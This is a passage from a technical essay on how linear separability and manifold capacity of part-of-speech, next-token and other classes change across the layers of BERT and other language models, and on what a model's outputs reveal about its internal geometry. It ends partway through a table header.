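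The peak in the middle layers makes sense given what the last layer has to produce. If the visible word is correct, the readout should return "light" whether it is a noun or a verb, so training does little to keep the two uses apart in the final vectors. Voita and colleagues found a similar decline when they checked whether words with nearby vectors shared a supertag, a detailed grammatical label for how a word combines with the phrases around it. In the masked model, nearest neighbours shared a supertag less often in the higher layers.

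A later paper by Chun and colleagues mistakenly describes the 2020 study as an analysis of static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. The study used contextual vectors. With static embeddings, an ambiguous word such as "light" would have the same vector as a noun and as a verb, so no amount of data could separate the two uses.

### Open and closed word classes

Linguists divide parts of speech into open classes, such as nouns and verbs, which keep gaining new words, and closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, which are small and rarely change. Mamou and colleagues found clearer emergence in the open classes, which contain many words.

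The difference again comes from the starting point. A few embeddings cover nearly all determiners, so the class is close to separable before the first layer, and context can only blur the separation. Each noun starts with its own embedding, so the noun cloud becomes compact only if the layers bring out something that "market", "rain" and "decision" have in common.

Results from a newer model look contradictory at first. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama-3-8B on an English corpus of about 250,000 tokens with 17 part-of-speech tags. It took vectors from layer 30, close to the output, and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a set of 131,072. It then used a linear classifier to identify each tag from these features. Closed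 classes were generally easier to recover than open ones, and nouns and verbs did best among the open classes.

The two findings are compatible, because closed classes can be the easiest to separate at any given layer even if open classes gain the most separability over the preceding layers. Bondielli and colleagues analysed the features of a single layer, so their results cannot show whether the tags emerged across layers in Llama-3-8B. Their flat boundary also lies in the space of the autoencoder's features. The autoencoder turns most features off for any given token, which is a non-linear step, so a hyperplane in that space need not correspond to a hyperplane in the space of the model's own vectors.

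### What the controls rule out

With shuffled labels, capacity stayed close to the baseline of 2/M, which is the same at every layer. A general change in the shape of the vectors, unrelated to the labels, therefore cannot explain why capacity rose with depth for the real labels.

Mamou and colleagues also ran a model with random weights, and it did not show the pattern seen in the trained models. This control matters because attention mixes in neighbouring words even without training. A hidden word after "the" is likely to be a noun or an adjective, and an untrained layer would pass on some trace of that "the". If random mixing were enough to make the tags emerge, the result would reflect English word order and the transformer's design rather than learning.

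When the words are visible, though, shuffling the labels one vector at a time does not control for repeated words. Suppose the 50 determiners in a sample consist of only five different words, and the vectors for each word nearly coincide. The class then behaves like five points instead of 50. If every class were like this, with its five words chosen at random, capacity would be 2/5, or 0.4, which is ten times the shuffled baseline, even without any grammatical structure. The shuffled baseline does not include this effect because shuffling individual vectors scatters the copies of each word over many classes.

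The value for part-of-speech tags at the embedding layer is 0.148, much higher than 0.04, but by the same calculation, classes of 13 or 14 unrelated words each would also reach it. Some of the 33 tags have fewer members than that and others have thousands, so we can't judge from this value alone how far BERT's embeddings group words by grammar.

Bondielli and colleagues used a stricter control for their classifiers. They gave each word a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so every "of" had the same wrong label. A classifier that had only memorised words would do as well on these labels as on the real ones. The researchers conclude that memorisation does not fully account for their results. The same control would give a fairer baseline for capacity at visible positions. It matters least for the ambiguous words, because their real tags differ between occurrences of the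 same word.

Repetition could also explain part of the rise at hidden positions. As the model identifies the missing determiner, vectors for the same determiner move closer together, so the class behaves more like a few points. The effect is small for open classes. If a sample of 50 nouns contains 45 different words, repetition raises the baseline only from 0.040 to 0.044.

### Dependency depth

Dependency depth did not fit the pattern of the other labels. Its classes have an order, unlike the 80 words or 33 tags, and this matters for the method. A word at depth 3 is closer to one at depth 4 than to one at depth 15.

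Random dichotomies group depths without regard to that order. Suppose a model encoded depth perfectly, as 22 evenly spaced points along a single line. A threshold on the line could separate shallow words from deep ones at any depth, but by Cover's formula, thresholds could produce only 44 of the roughly 4.2 million possible dichotomies. Depth would therefore have a very low capacity even though a word's position on the line would give its depth exactly. The exception is thus poor evidence that these models don't encode sentence structure.

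### Capacity during fine-tuning

The results so far come from models that had only their original training. Mamou and colleagues also tracked capacity while they fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, continuing its training on this new task with the correct tags supplied. They compared capacity with the model's F1 score, a measure of labelling accuracy between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed tags and false ones.

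| Update step | Capacity for part-of-speech tags | Dimensions needed for 33 tags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0903 | about 365 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.2361 | about 140 | 0.87 |
| Meaningless labels | 0.04 | 825 | |

The number of dimensions is again the number of classes divided by the capacity. Between the two steps, capacity rose from roughly 40% below its embedding-layer value to about 60% above it, so fine-tuning more than made up for the loss at visible positions.

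Under the margin formula for radius and dimension, the clouds' radius would have to shrink from about 1.0 to 0.44 to produce this rise if their dimension stayed at 20. If the radius instead stayed at 1, the dimension would have to fall from 20 to about 6.5. These figures are illustrations and leave out correlations between the clouds. Fifty updates are very few compared with BERT's original training, which suggests that BERT already contained the information about parts of speech and that fine-tuning mostly made it easier to extract.

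The study reports a correlation of 0.93 between capacity and F1 during fine-tuning, based on only five points. These points are not independent, because they come from successive steps of one training process, and any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly. Even five independent measurements would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.27 to almost 1.

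At step 1, in the first row of the table, capacity was already more than twice the meaningless level, but F1 was close to zero. The classifier on top of BERT had only just begun to learn, so it could not yet use whatever structure the vectors had. F1 would have risen over the next 49 steps even if BERT's own weights had stayed fixed. To find out how much of the actual rise in F1 came from the new geometry, we would have to train the same classifier on frozen vectors and compare its F1 with the 0.87. How well capacity agrees with a fully trained probe's accuracy depends on how much training data the probe gets.

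## What makes classes more or less separable from layer to layer?

In BERT, some classes became easier to separate with depth and others became harder. Within a transformer layer, matrix multiplication alone cannot create linear separability, but non-linear functions can create or destroy it. Attention can also bring information about a label to a position that lacked it.

### What an affine map can and cannot change

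An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant: y = Mx + c. Suppose the map loses no dimension, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Two classes are then linearly separable after the map exactly when they were separable before it:

- If v·y = b separates the outputs, then (Mᵀv)·x = b − v·c separates the inputs.
- If w·x = b separates the inputs, choose a v for which Mᵀv = w. Then v·y = b + v·c separates the outputs.

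(Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped.) The first line holds for every affine map, but the second requires a map that loses no dimension, because otherwise there may be no suitable v. An affine map that drops dimensions can therefore make separable classes inseparable, but no affine map can make inseparable classes separable.

Manifold capacity, unlike linear separability, can change under an invertible affine map. In the earlier example, 256 vectors are at right angles, with an extra coordinate of +0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. Multiplying that coordinate by 10,000 is such a map, and a hyperplane separates the classes before and after. But the signed vectors then all point in nearly the same direction, so the critical dimension falls from about 128 to about 0.52, and capacity rises from 0.016 to about 3.8. Part of a rise in capacity between two layers may therefore come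 from linear stretching alone.

### What a non-linear function can change

The feed-forward part of a layer typically applies an affine map, then a non-linear function to each coordinate, then a second affine map. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Two ReLU units are enough for the example with class A at −1 and +1 and class B at 0. First, an affine map sends each x to the pair (x, −x). The three points become (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), which still lie on a line with B in the middle. ReLU then gives (relu(x), relu(−x)):

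- −1 becomes (0, 1)
- +1 becomes (1, 0)
- 0 becomes (0, 0)

The two A points now each have coordinates that add up to 1, and the B point's coordinates add up to 0, so the line where the coordinates add up to one half separates the classes.

ReLU can also make classes inseparable. If an earlier step had shifted the three points to −3, −2 and −1, a single ReLU unit would send them all to zero, and no later function could separate them.

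Normalisation can also change separability when it divides each vector by a number that depends on that vector. For example, if class A consists of the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class B is the point halfway between them, (½, ½), no line can separate the classes. Dividing every vector by its length leaves class A where it was and moves class B to about (0.71, 0.71), so a line can then separate them.

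### Measuring partial separability

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, propose a measure that can register progress before two classes are fully separable. It uses half-spaces, which consist of a hyperplane and everything on one side of it:

s(A, B) = 1 − (the fewest B points in any half-space that contains all of A) / (the number of A points)

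A value of 1 means the classes are linearly separable. In the three-point example, any half-line that contains both −1 and +1 also contains 0, so s(A, B) is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. With the classes swapped, any half-line that contains 0 must also contain at least one of the A points, so s(B, A) is 1 − 1/1, or 0. After the two ReLU units, both values are 1. The measure is negative when the B points that must be included outnumber the A points.

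Wei and colleagues prove that an affine map that loses no dimension leaves s unchanged, whatever the value of s. As in the two-line proof, this is because each half-space before the map corresponds to one after it that contains the same points.

They also give a condition under which a non-linear function is certain to help. It covers ReLU and two smoother functions, GELU and SiLU, which multiply each coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the coordinate. The argument starts from the half-space with the fewest intruders and follows the direction that points straight out of it. From the coordinates before the function, one can bound how far each point will land in that direction. If every B point that was already outside is certain to land beyond all of A, no existing separation is lost. Any intruder that is also certain to land beyond A is a gain. With R such intruders,

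s after ≥ s before + R / (the number of A points)

A second theorem describes how a preceding affine map can arrange this. The map passes pairs of coordinates, g(x) and −g(x), to the function, with g close to zero for the intruders and far from zero for A. The three-point example does this with g(x) = x.

A given layer in a real network may not meet the theorems' condition. Wei and colleagues tested how often it holds on artificial data with 40 points in A and 16 intruders, so s started at 0.6. In each of 18,360 cases, they scaled and shifted the points, applied one of the three functions and computed s exactly. The part of the condition that protects existing separation held in 8,202 cases, and the gain was never smaller than the guarantee. The guarantee is conservative for the smooth functions. Along the direction it uses, it predicted every intruder that ReLU moved out, but on average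 only 7% to 26% of those that GELU or SiLU moved out, depending on the data. Separability fell below its starting value in about 18% of the ReLU cases, about 4% of the GELU cases and about 3% of the SiLU cases. In two thirds of the ReLU failures, the shift had sent every point to zero.

The other main test used a vision transformer trained on 100,000 images from 200 classes. For each class, Wei and colleagues searched for a hyperplane that separates it from all the other classes, before and after the GELU function in each of the network's 12 feed-forward blocks. The counts below are averages over five searches.

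| Feed-forward block | Untrained, before GELU | Untrained, after GELU | Trained, before GELU | Trained, after GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 65 | 7 | 177 |
| Second | 8 | 99 | 173 | 177 |
| Third | 16 | 101 | 177 | 177 |

The jump from 7 to 177 classes in the first trained block is weaker evidence for the power of the non-linear function than it appears, because the search can miss a separating hyperplane. In the second trained block, the search found one for 72 classes at the input and for 173 after the affine map, although the theorem implies that the true numbers are equal.

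Second, GELU gives the points more dimensions to occupy. Wei and colleagues joined the vectors of all 50 image tokens into one, so the 100,000 points lie in 19,200 dimensions before GELU and can spread over 76,800 after it. The ratio of points to dimensions falls from 5.2 to 1.3, which is below Cover's transition at 2, so after GELU a hyperplane could separate almost any random labelling of points in general position. The untrained network also gained 65 classes in its first block, which suggests that the extra dimensions account for some of the effect.

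None of these main experiments used a language model, and Wei and colleagues leave attention to future work.

### How attention moves a label to a new position

The feed-forward part of a layer works on each token's vector separately, so it can only reformat the information already in that vector. Attention can also add information from other positions.

The subject is singular in "The key to the cabinets" and plural in "The keys to the cabinets". If both phrases split into the same number of tokens, the vector for "cabinets" is identical in both at the embedding layer, so no function of that vector, linear or nonlinear, can recover the subject's number. A single attention step that copies information from "key" or "keys" to "cabinets" can make the singular and plural cases linearly separable there.

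Attention adds no information to the sequence as a whole, because the model computes every vector from the same input tokens. The label was already available at "key" or "keys", and attention only made it available at a second position. If the attention weights were fixed, this step would be an affine map of all the sequence's vectors joined end to end, so it could not make any label newly separable in that joined vector. But the model computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so attention is non-linear and can reformat information as well as move it.

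A researcher who sees separability rise between two layers can partly distinguish these sources by also measuring separability between the attention and feed-forward steps. A rise across the feed-forward step must come from reformatting, but a rise across the attention step could come from either source.

The same mixing can make classes harder to separate, as it did for visible words in BERT.

### How training pulls vectors together and apart

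So far we have seen what a layer can do. What it actually does depends on training. For an autoregressive model, we can treat the next token as the class label of each final vector, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) points out that next-token training resembles multinomial logistic regression, a standard linear method for sorting points into many classes. The loss is smallest when the readout gives the actual next token a high probability. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the direction in which a final vector h would have to move to raise that probability fastest:

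direction = w(next token) − the average of w over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities

The readout has a weight vector w(t) for each token t. If two contexts both continue with "market", training pushes their final vectors towards the weights for "market" and away from those of tokens the model wrongly predicted. Training therefore tends to bring together vectors with the same next token and separate them from the rest.

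In image classifiers, this process can end in neural collapse, in which all final vectors of a class converge to a single point and the class centres spread out evenly. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) explains why language models lack the usual conditions for it. These models have far more classes than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and training usually stops long before the error reaches zero. Identical contexts can also have different continuations, so the classes overlap, as they did for hidden words in BERT. For example, more than half of the children's stories in the paper's dataset start with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of these continue with a comma.

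Wu and Papyan trained small models of up to 205 million parameters on these stories and found partial collapse across 230 models. As models got larger and trained longer, vectors with the same next token clustered more tightly relative to the distances between clusters, and predictions on new text improved. Size and training time could explain both trends. In 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, tightness accounted for about 19% of the variation in validation loss, with a p-value of 0.0485, so the separate effect of collapse is uncertain. Wu and Papyan measured only the final layer.

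In larger models, most of the variation remains within classes. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped vectors from the second-to-last layer of 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by next token. Differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. The classes can still be linearly separable, because vectors within a class can vary widely in directions parallel to a separating hyperplane without crossing it.

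Abrahao also proves that some spread is unavoidable. Take a category of two tokens, and let q be the probability that the model gives the first one when the next token is one of the two. If q depends on the context, the vectors in this category must have an average squared distance D from their mean of at least

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

where q̄ is the average of q, I is the information that the context gives about the choice (in natural-log units), and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' readout weights. If q is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, then q̄ is 0.5 and I is about 0.37, so D must be at least 1.47/R². A category such as nouns cannot shrink to a point as long as the model uses context to choose between nouns.

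Abrahao interprets the large variance within each next-token class as stored context. There is stronger evidence linking information to a smaller component of the variance, the distances between the average vectors of different tokens in the same category. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping, these distances were greater in categories where context gave more information about the choice of token, while the total variance showed no such relationship. Some of the variance within a class must also come from prediction itself, since two contexts can both continue with "market" even when their other likely continuations are very different.

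A model still benefits from storing context that it does not need for the next token, because later predictions can use it. In "The keys to the cabinets are", the plural of "keys" helps little in predicting "to", but it helps the model choose "are" over "is" after "cabinets". The model can get the subject's number by attending back to "keys", so training on the verb favors keeping the plural in the vector at "keys". This pressure ends only at the last layer's output, which no attention step reads. We should therefore expect the final vectors to fit the next-token classes more closely than the middle ones do.

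The form of attention can affect how separable classes are. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) reports that a modified attention head made vectors with different next tokens more separable than in a standard transformer.

### Does next-token information rise steadily with depth?

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, claim that every layer improves next-token prediction by about the same factor. At each layer they fitted a linear regression from the vectors to the next token, and recorded the prediction residual (PR), the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained. Their law is

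PR at layer l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × PR at layer 1

with ρ a little below 1. The logarithm of PR should therefore fall in a straight line. In models including GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mamba (which is not a transformer), its correlation with the layer number was between −0.983 and −0.997.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The regression predicts the token's number in the vocabulary list, as if the order of that list were meaningful. When He and Su shuffled the numbering, PR still fell with depth, but the law of equal steps became unclear. The same happened when they used a standard measure of class separation instead. For each model, they also chose the dataset with the strongest correlation out of eight, which favours a straight line.

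The improvement can also be very small. For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so PR falls by only about 7% over the model's 12 layers. The actual readout uses a separate set of weights for each token and can do far better than a regression on a single number.

He and Su's results therefore support the claim that next-token prediction generally improves with depth, but not their stronger conclusion that all layers contribute equally. In four models, they also found that the vectors got worse at predicting the current and previous tokens while they got better at predicting the next ones. Voita and colleagues had found that their smaller next-word model similarly lost information about the current token.

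### Why other measures peak in the middle layers

Research on intrinsic dimension gives less consistent results. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move locally while staying within a set of points. A curved line has intrinsic dimension 1, even if it winds through hundreds of dimensions. A common estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The two distances tend to be more similar in higher dimensions, and under the estimator's assumptions the average of ln(second distance / first distance) is 1 divided by the dimension. An average of 0.05 therefore means about 20 dimensions. This calculation uses no class labels, unlike that of manifold dimension in the theory of capacity.

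Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of five language models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced this peak with 50,000 Wikipedia passages, using each passage's last-token vector. OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second peak in their late layers. In six smaller models, Mabrok also found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls, and that it is only 1% to 3% of the number of coordinates.

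Linear separability can change while intrinsic dimension stays the same, so the two need not peak at the same layer. For example, mapping the three points on a line to (x, x²) puts them on a parabola at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The curve's intrinsic dimension is still 1, but a horizontal line now separates the classes.

The usefulness of the middle layers for other tasks is more direct evidence. Cheng and colleagues report that vectors from the high-dimensional phase are the first that transfer well to other language tasks. Researchers have also fitted linear maps from each layer to recordings of human brain activity. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), the layers at the peak in dimensionality fit the recordings best. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which tested Qwen3 and an embedding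 model, the best layers came just after the last high-dimensional phase.

These middle peaks are compatible with He and Su's steady improvement because the studies test for different information. The next token is the model's output, so training favors making it easier to read all the way to the last layer. The meaning and grammar of the input help produce that output, but they can fade in later layers. BERT showed both patterns. Hidden words became more separable across the layers, while the parts of speech of ambiguous words were most separable in the middle.

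The peak in intrinsic dimension may also depend on which vectors a researcher collects. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models solved grade-school maths problems, intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers rather than peaking, while probes got better at identifying an abstract rule across two vocabularies with no words in common. This study took a vector at every step of each written solution, whereas *Tracing the complexity profiles* took one from each of many unrelated passages. Successive steps of one solution share most of their context, so their vectors may vary in fewer ways. The studies also used different estimators, so finding out which difference matters would require comparing both kinds of text in the same model with the same estimator.

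## Can internal structure be inferred from a model's outputs?

Outputs are easier to observe than internal vectors, and they are often all that outsiders can see of a commercial model. Correct outputs guarantee some linear separability at the very end of the network, but we can infer much less from them about the geometry of the classes there, and very little about earlier layers.

### What correct answers guarantee

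Suppose a model answers questions with "yes" or "no". Let h be the vector that enters the readout, and let w(yes) and w(no) be the readout's weights for the two tokens. The model scores "yes" above "no" exactly when

(w(yes) − w(no))·h > 0

Suppose a language model gives "yes" a higher logit than "no" for every question whose correct answer is "yes", and a lower logit for every question whose correct answer is "no". Then a hyperplane with the weights w(yes) − w(no), the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, separates the final hidden vectors for the two groups of questions. If the model ranks the two tokens correctly on only 90% of the questions, the same hyperplane classifies 90% of the vectors correctly, which doesn't establish that the groups are separable.

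This argument applies to the vector that enters the readout, which in most recent transformers is the output of a final normalisation. If the normalisation only divides each vector by a positive number and rescales its coordinates, the groups are also separable just before it, because dividing by a positive number cannot move a vector across a hyperplane through the origin. We can't infer separability any earlier than that. The last feed-forward step may have made inseparable groups separable, as the two ReLU units did for three points on a line, and attention may have brought the answer to this position only in the last layer. The vectors at layer 6, taken over all positions, determine the output, so they must contain the distinction in some form, but so must the input text, and that form need not be linearly separable.

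The argument also covers only pairs of tokens. If a model always picks the right answer out of five, there are ten separating hyperplanes, one for each pair of answers. But there may be no hyperplane that separates one answer from the other four, as in the earlier example of three words at −1, 0 and +1.

### The same outputs from different geometry

Take any invertible matrix A. Replace each final vector h with Ah, and replace the readout matrix W with WA⁻¹. The scores are then

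WA⁻¹ × Ah = Wh

so the model gives the same output for every input. Linear separability is also unchanged, because A is an invertible affine map. But unless A only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space, it changes the angles between vectors, and radius and capacity can change with them.

For example, let the final vector be (1, 1) for a "yes" question and (−1, 1) for a "no" question, and let the readout weights for the two tokens be (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The correct token then scores 2 and the other scores 0. Multiplying each vector by its label gives the signed vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90° apart. By the cone formula, the critical dimension N* is 1 and the two-class capacity is 2.

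Now suppose we shrink the second coordinate of every vector tenfold and multiply the readout weights on that coordinate by ten. The vectors become (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), the weights become (1, 10) and (−1, 10), and the scores are still 2 and 0. But the signed vectors are now 11.4° apart, so N* falls to about 0.56 and capacity rises to about 3.55. If we shrink the first coordinate instead, capacity falls to about 1.39. We can get any capacity between 4/3 and 4 by choosing how much to shrink either coordinate, without changing the outputs.

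This edit is possible in many real models. Their final normalisation ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned number, so one can divide that number by ten and multiply every token's readout weight on that coordinate by ten. (A model that uses one matrix for both its token embeddings and its readout would first need a separate copy for the readout.) The capacity of the vectors that enter the readout therefore depends partly on a choice of scale that one cannot infer from the outputs.

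### When outputs determine the final vectors up to a linear map

Under certain conditions, such a change of coordinates is the only freedom that the outputs leave. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a short proof. It starts from the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens a and b:

ln(p(a)/p(b)) = (w(a) − w(b))·h

Suppose a second model, with final vectors h′ and readout weights w′, gives the same probabilities for every input. Then (w(a) − w(b))·h must equal (w′(a) − w′(b))·h′ for every pair of tokens. If the vectors have M dimensions, choose M pairs and write the differences in readout weights as the rows of two matrices, D for the first model and D′ for the second. This gives

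Dh = D′h′

If both matrices are invertible, h′ = D′⁻¹D h, so the same linear map turns the first model's final vector into the second's for every input.

The proof assumes that the two models have exactly equal probabilities and the same number of dimensions, M. It also requires M linearly independent differences between tokens' readout weights, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, and BERT has more than enough, with 30,000 tokens and 768 dimensions.

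The "yes" and "no" example fails the diversity condition because it has only two tokens in two dimensions. The second coordinate adds the same amount to both scores, so changing it doesn't change the probabilities. Adding a third token with readout weights (0, 0) would make the second coordinate affect the probabilities, because the new token's probability relative to "yes" depends on both coordinates.

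When the conditions hold, any two classes that are linearly separable at the last layer of one model are also linearly separable at the last layer of the other, even if the class labels are not tokens. For example, if a hyperplane separates nouns from verbs among one model's final vectors, a hyperplane also separates them among the other's.

The equation also lets a researcher study the final vectors without seeing them. The M log-ratios in Dh can be computed from the output probabilities alone, and they are an invertible linear image of h. A separating hyperplane therefore exists among the log-ratios exactly when one exists among the final vectors, and a researcher who knows the probabilities of enough tokens could look for it. The generated text alone is not enough. Even the full probabilities would not give the capacity of the final vectors, because applying D can change the capacity.

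*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the requirements of diversity and equal dimensions. It divides each final vector into a part that affects the next-token probabilities and a remainder that does not. It proves that two models give the same probabilities in every context if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts that affect the probabilities, with a matching map for the readout weights. The remainders can differ in any way, including non-linearly. A label that is separable in one model only because of the remainder may therefore not be separable in another model with identical outputs.

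They also define a kind of linear probing that depends on the model's own answers. A model can be linearly probed for a question such as "Is the text written in English?" if a linear function of its vector for the text alone gives the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would assign if the question were appended. If this linear function uses only the part of the vector that affects the probabilities, and the readout directions for the answers meet a similar condition, then either all models with the same next-token probabilities have this property or none do. The theorem doesn't establish which. The probe also matches the model's answers rather than the truth, so if the model answers "yes" for a Dutch text, a perfect probe will too.

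In practice, the remainder may be small. Researchers often plot vectors along the few directions in which they vary most and find regular patterns, such as parallel lines between related words. Marconato and colleagues point out that a large remainder would dominate those directions and hide the patterns. Their theorem doesn't explain why the remainder would be small, but they suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may be responsible.

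### When outputs are nearly the same

Two separately trained language models never have exactly the same probabilities, so it matters whether the theorems hold approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the theorems need not hold even approximately if we measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/p′) weighted by p, where p and p′ are the first and second models' probabilities for the same token.

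The KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, but the proof of linear identifiability depends on them as much as on likely ones. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁴ and another gives it 10⁻⁸. The log-ratio between that token and the most likely one then differs by about 9.2 between the two models, even though the token adds less than 0.001 to the KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues use this gap to build pairs of models with very similar outputs. In the first model, the final vector for each input points most nearly towards the readout weights of the correct label. The second model is arranged the same way, except that the labels have swapped directions. As the readout weights get longer, both models give nearly all the probability to the same label and differ only in how they divide the rest. In one series, increasing the length of the weights from 3 to 18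 reduced the KL divergence between their outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the two sets of final vectors, which is 1 when they are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

They found a milder form of this swap in networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The final vectors had only two dimensions. In one training run, the truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters, and in another it lay between the automobile and horse clusters. The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. If the ten clusters lie around a circle, a straight line can separate trucks and ships from the other eight classes in the first network but not in the second.

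This result is weaker than the theorem because the two trained networks performed similarly but did not have similar outputs; the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. The order of the clusters is also unusually important in two dimensions. In nine or more dimensions, a hyperplane could split ten small clusters in general position into any two groups.

Nielsen and colleagues also prove a positive result for a stricter measure of closeness, which compares the log-probabilities of all labels, including very unlikely ones. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, and some further conditions hold, the dissimilarity between their final vectors is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00065 for vectors with 768 dimensions. The threshold is 0.25 for the two-dimensional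 CIFAR-10 networks, but even these were about 1.55 apart. Models may still be more alike than the bound guarantees, since in tests on artificial data, wider networks had both closer outputs by this measure and more similar final vectors.

### Earlier layers have more freedom

The identifiability theorems apply to the vector that enters the readout. Whether similar results hold for intermediate layers is an open problem, according to Nielsen and colleagues. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last hidden layers were more linearly related across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorems, although they don't strictly cover these models, whose vectors differ in dimension and whose outputs are not identical.

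Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a hidden layer has in a simple case, a network that multiplies its input x by two matrices in turn:

output = W₂W₁x

In a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x, the hidden vector is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden vector to QW₁x but doesn't change the output. The hidden layer can also carry features of the input that the task does not require, as long as W₂ maps them to zero. A label that depends on these features may therefore be linearly separable in one network's hidden layer and absent from the hidden layer of another network with the same outputs.

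Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy of categories. They also trained a linear decoder on the hidden layer, then changed the weights in small random steps that preserved the outputs. The decoder soon failed, but a newly trained one could still recover the network's output, since W₂ does so. A probe's failure after further training is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the information.

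Non-linear networks can also produce the same outputs from different internal representations. Braun and colleagues took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. A hidden unit with outgoing weights of zero can have any incoming weights without affecting the output, so adding one could make a new label separable in the hidden layer.

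Training may not produce such networks, even though they exist. Braun and colleagues show that small random errors in the weights would favour a much narrower set of solutions. For example, a network with one hidden unit, an input of 1 and weights q and 1/q always outputs 1. An error in the first weight affects the output in proportion to 1/q, and an error in the second affects it in proportion to q. The expected squared error therefore grows with q² + 1/q², which is 2 when q is 1 and about 100 when q is 10.

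In larger linear networks, the solutions that best withstand errors in the weights have hidden vectors that the training data determine up to a rotation or reflection. Rotating or reflecting the vectors doesn't change capacity, so in this setting capacity would be a property of the task and the data. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data imposes the same constraint. Braun and colleagues suggest that penalties on large weights, which are common in training, may have a similar effect to errors in the weights. They can prove the constraint only for linear networks, but their experiments with ReLU networks also suggest it, since adding noise to the weights reduced accuracy faster in most of the altered networks than in the originals.

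*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so its complete behaviour is a single picture. One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search. The researchers trained another by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same skull. Each hidden neuron's activity across all pixels also forms a picture, and these pictures differed greatly between the two networks.

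Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute the same concept independently, and entangled because changing one feature of the image also disturbs unrelated ones. They describe their evidence as coming from a toy domain and hypothesise that the same is true of large models. Even if they are right, linear separability might not reveal the fracture, because two disconnected parts that compute the same feature can make it just as separable as one part would.

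### One readout, many prompts

In the examples with identical outputs, changes in later weights offset any change in the vectors that would have affected the scores. Changing only the prompt leaves all the weights the same, so accuracy can change even if capacity does not. *The Geometry of Prompting* tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and repeated the experiments with the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions.

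The researchers used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write 1,000 sentences, each labeled with a sentiment (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise), a topic (such as health or sports) and an intent (such as literal or sarcastic). Each type of label had five balanced categories, and the test half of the data contained 100 sentences per category. The researchers repeated the single-task experiments on a public collection of news articles and a public collection of questions.

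An instruction prompt listed the possible categories before the sentence. A demonstration prompt instead gave 1 to 40 example sentences with their categories. The control had only the sentence and the word "Category:". A further experiment used soft prompts, which are short sequences of vectors placed before the input and adjusted by gradient descent while the model stays fixed.

They measured capacity at each layer for two vectors. The sentence vector is the average over the test sentence's tokens, and the last-token vector is taken at the position where the model has to produce the category. Each dichotomy set one category against the other four, rather than splitting the categories at random. The table compares the results for sentiment.

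| Prompt | Accuracy | Last-token capacity in late layers | Sentence capacity in early and middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
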